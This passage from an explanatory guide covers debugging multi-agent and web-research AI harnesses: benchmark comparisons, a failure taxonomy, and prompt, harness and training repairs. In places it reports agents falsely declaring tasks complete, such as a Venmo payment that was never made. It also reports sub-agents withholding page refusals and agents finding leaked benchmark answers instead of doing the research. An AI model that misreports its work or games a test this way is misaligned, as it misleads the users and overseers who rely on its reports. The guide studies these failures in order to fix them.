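At this level, the test hardly separates the leaders, with Kimi K3.1 Pro and LongCat-2.5 only two or three questions apart. Their set-ups were also quite different. Kimi K3.1 Pro had up to 500 steps, while LongCat-2.5 had up to 1,024 rounds in a harness its developer built for the test. An earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 91.2% when the harness compressed its context and 90.4% without compression.

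Comparisons in launch announcements need care. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.2% a new state of the art and listed Mythos 5 at 88.0%, but GPT-5.6 Sol used four agents and Mythos 5 used one. Mythos 5 had already scored 93.3% with several agents. By the formula above, the margin of error for 1,266 questions is about 2.3 points, so Mythos 5's gain of 5.3 points from extra agents is well outside the margin, while GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 1.8 points is within it.

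Leaked answers are also a problem for any public test. Researchers quote questions in their papers, and if a page also gives the answer, an agent can find it by searching for the question's wording instead of doing the research. A developer can look for this by searching the trace for the benchmark's name. Models can also learn answers in training, so *LiveBrowseComp* uses facts from the previous 90 days. Search engines change from day to day, so *BrowseComp-Plus* gives every agent the same fixed library, with documents that people have verified. This lets researchers test the search tool, the agent and the citations separately.

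GAIA combines web browsing with reasoning and other tool use, such as reading files. Chen and colleagues tested five models, which scored between 43.3% and 69.4% with the original harness and between 61.7% and 84.4% after repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score. A GAIA score therefore depends partly on the harness. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's single-agent score was 20 points higher in the study of steering by Feng and colleagues than in the AOrchestra study.

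A newer test, BU Bench, has agents operate live websites, including forms, PDFs and downloaded files. According to Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the 100 tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on that lead is also about 12 points. The run cost $580.87, or $7.26 per completed task. Browser Use makes the library that ran the agents, so the test measures how well models work with its own product.

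### What goes wrong in multi-agent traces

A developer can't learn what to fix from a benchmark score. The most widely used list of failures in multi-agent systems comes from Cemri and colleagues. Six annotators read more than 150 traces from five systems, most of which were built to write software or solve mathematics problems. They started without fixed categories, then named and grouped the failures they saw. Three annotators then labelled the same small sets of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. A language model acting as a judge used the definitions to label a larger collection of traces, covering seven systems and over 200 tasks.

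| Category | Failure and its share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design (41.8%) | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task (11.0%), not knowing when to stop (9.8%), losing the conversation history (3.3%), disobeying a role (0.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (36.9%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent (0.2%) |
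| Verification (21.3%) | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

These percentages are shares of labels, and a rare failure can do a lot of damage. Withholding information accounts for only 1.7% here, but unreported page refusals were probably one reason delegation did worse in the study by Stojanovska and colleagues.

The categories have changed since an earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, which had 18 kinds of failure in four groups. Other researchers have since applied the 14-part list to new systems. For example, *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies it to systems that adapt how their agents collaborate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched two of three observed failures to the list. In one of them, later agents turned thin evidence into a confident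 probability because none of them checked it. The third failure, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their views, did not clearly fit any category.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) makes a larger revision for agents that serve different people and keep their information private. It argues that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, which together make up 22.8% of the original labels, don't arise when each agent has its own context. For web research, this claim is too strong about repeated steps, because Stojanovska and colleagues found that sub-agents with separate contexts repeated their own searches in different words.

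### Repairing the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest repair, and it works when the model lacked an instruction it could follow. Cemri and colleagues tried better prompts and a different arrangement of agents in two systems. With ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, the share of correct programs in one test rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with better prompts and to 40.6% with the new arrangement. Those figures match 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, so the two repairs differ by only two programs and their ranking is uncertain. With AG2 running GPT-4 on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 84.75% to 89.75% with better prompts and to 85.5% with a new arrangement.

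Chen and colleagues compared prompt repairs with repairs to the whole harness, again with GPT-5 mini:

| Repair | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| Prompt only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| Prompt and other parts of the harness | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |

Repairing the prompt alone delivered about 40% of the full gain on GAIA and about 10% on AppWorld and Terminal-Bench. The limited gain on GAIA makes sense because the agent's problems included missing API settings and document formats its tools couldn't read. A prompt can't supply the text of a file that a tool failed to open. Prompt repairs can also help one model and hurt another, as the instruction to report refused pages did in the study by Stojanovska and colleagues.

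### Repairing the harness

Chen and colleagues collected about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents to see what developers fix. About 45% of these records concerned the harness. In 29 of the 30 projects, they found flaws in how the run was controlled, in the tools and in the records kept for diagnosis.

In one example from AppWorld, an agent had to request a payment through a simulated Venmo app. The documentation it had read listed the recipient's email address as required, but the agent left it out. The harness caught the resulting API error and recorded the step as a success. The agent then declared the task complete, although no payment request existed. The repair showed the model the API error and made the harness check that a payment request existed before accepting the work as finished.

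Their system, HarnessFix, automates this in four stages:

1. One agent links each step in the trace to the earlier text it used and to the code or prompt that controlled it.
2. A second agent works backwards from the failure to the responsible step and groups failures with the same cause.
3. A third writes a patch limited to the parts of the harness involved.
4. A fourth tests the patch on separate questions and rejects it if too many previously solved ones now fail.

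On 80 failed runs that people had also diagnosed, the system found the responsible step 55% of the time from the raw trace and 85% of the time with the links. The GAIA score was 61.7% with the final test and 55.6% without it, so a developer who repairs a harness by hand should also rerun the questions it used to get right.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a looser method. They gave Claude Code a folder with the code, scores and traces of every harness tried so far and had it write new ones, typically about 60 per search. In a text-classification task, the best harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for a leading hand-designed harness that used more than four times as much context. On problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a harness that retrieved solved examples raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which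 were not used in the search.

For someone debugging by hand, the most useful result is that raw traces helped much more than written summaries. When Claude Code was given only code and scores, the median harness it wrote reached 34.6%. Adding summaries of the runs raised this only to 34.9%, because they left out whatever explained the failures. Access to the raw traces raised it to 50.0%.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search produced a harness that scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one of the hand-built harnesses it started from. This is weaker evidence, because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks and the gap is under two tasks, though they did check for answers copied into the code. The search log also gives a useful example of testing changes separately. Two early versions changed both the prompt and the program, and both did worse. Claude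 Code identified the prompt as the likely cause, tested the other changes without it, and later found its best version by making a smaller addition.

Chen and colleagues ran both methods on GAIA from the same starting harness. HarnessFix scored 61.7% and *Meta-Harness* 56.7%, a difference of three questions. *Meta-Harness* also used 64% more tokens for the search.

How much a repair helps depends partly on the model. The GAIA harness repaired for GPT-5 mini raised four other models' scores by 5.5 to 9.5 points, but repairs made for each of those models raised their scores by 14.5 to 17.7 points. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) recommends testing a repair with the agent that will run it, since a fix that works for a stronger model may fail for a weaker one.

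Diagnosing a failed run can help even before anyone changes the harness. *AgentTether* (2026) carries the diagnosis into the next attempt and steps in only when the agent drifts again. On a set of simulated banking tasks, it recovered 59% of the tasks that Qwen3.7-max had first failed and 65% of GPT-5.4's. Across all the tests, it did better than retrying without a diagnosis.

### Training the model to delegate

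The remaining fault may be in the model if an orchestrator still launches 50 sub-agents for a simple question after the developer has rewritten the prompt and limited the launches. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would replace most hand-written delegation rules. It compared those rules to "let's think step by step", which people added to prompts until training made it unnecessary. A trained orchestrator could also choose the number and type of sub-agents for each task, which a developer can't set in advance. Epoch expected announcements of such models within a year or two.

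In January 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with an "agent swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and left the sub-agents' weights unchanged, which made it easier to tell whether good delegation had earned the reward. Early in training, it also rewarded launching agents in parallel, because orchestrators otherwise tended to do everything in sequence. On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone, 74.9% with a harness that managed its context and 78.4% as a swarm, so most of the improvement was available without sub-agents.

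Delegation has since moved into the main developers' standard products. OpenAI sells a setting of GPT-5.6 that runs four agents by default, and Willison describes the sub-agent pattern as now part of OpenAI's core API. Anthropic tested multi-agent orchestration as a capability of Claude Opus 5. These examples don't show how much of the models' skill at delegation came from training. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) jointly trains a model to solve tasks and edit its own harness. Its 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as *Meta-Harness* on text classification without a stronger model to write the code.

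Epoch's forecast was right about the direction, but the prompts have not disappeared. Claude Code still relies on written descriptions of sub-agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything in *MS-Eval* and did much worse as a result. For most developers, training is also the last repair to try, because it needs many graded runs and access to the model's weights. But the small orchestrators that Ruan, Feng and their colleagues trained improved by about 10 points on GAIA, so training can be worthwhile for a system that runs the same kind of task all day.

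### From symptom to first repair

Different faults can produce the same symptom, so it is best to make one change at a time and, after each change, rerun the failed questions and then the ones that used to succeed.

| Symptom in the trace | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| A year in the answer appears on no opened page | The model answered from memory | Have the harness reject years without an opened source |
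| The first query contains a year nobody supplied | The model is checking a guess | Tell it to search by title and author only |
| Reworded searches return no new addresses | The results give the model no other lead | After three, suggest a different kind of source |
| The run ends with a raw call or "I'll look that up" | The parser missed a call, or the model never wrote one | Print the full prompt and output, fix the parser, then ask for the call again |
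| The model picks the wrong tool | Two tools have similar descriptions | Merge them or rewrite the descriptions |
| The agent reports success but nothing changed | The harness hid an error | Show the error and check the effect before accepting the answer |
| A sub-agent looks up a song instead of a novel | The orchestrator rewrote the question | Copy the user's words into every task message |
| Two sub-agents open the same pages | Their tasks overlap | Give each task clear limits, or use one agent |
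| The orchestrator keeps sending tasks to a blocked site | The return message left out the refusal | Have the harness add failed calls to the message |
| The orchestrator rejects a correct year | It has no evidence to weigh against its memory | Require the address and the supporting sentence |
| The agent repeats finished work after a summary | The summary lost its place in the task | Keep a list of finished work and the last few steps word for word |
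| Most simple questions lead to a launch | The launch rules are vague, or the model delegates by habit | Remove the launch tool for simple questions, and consider training only if the habit persists elsewhere |
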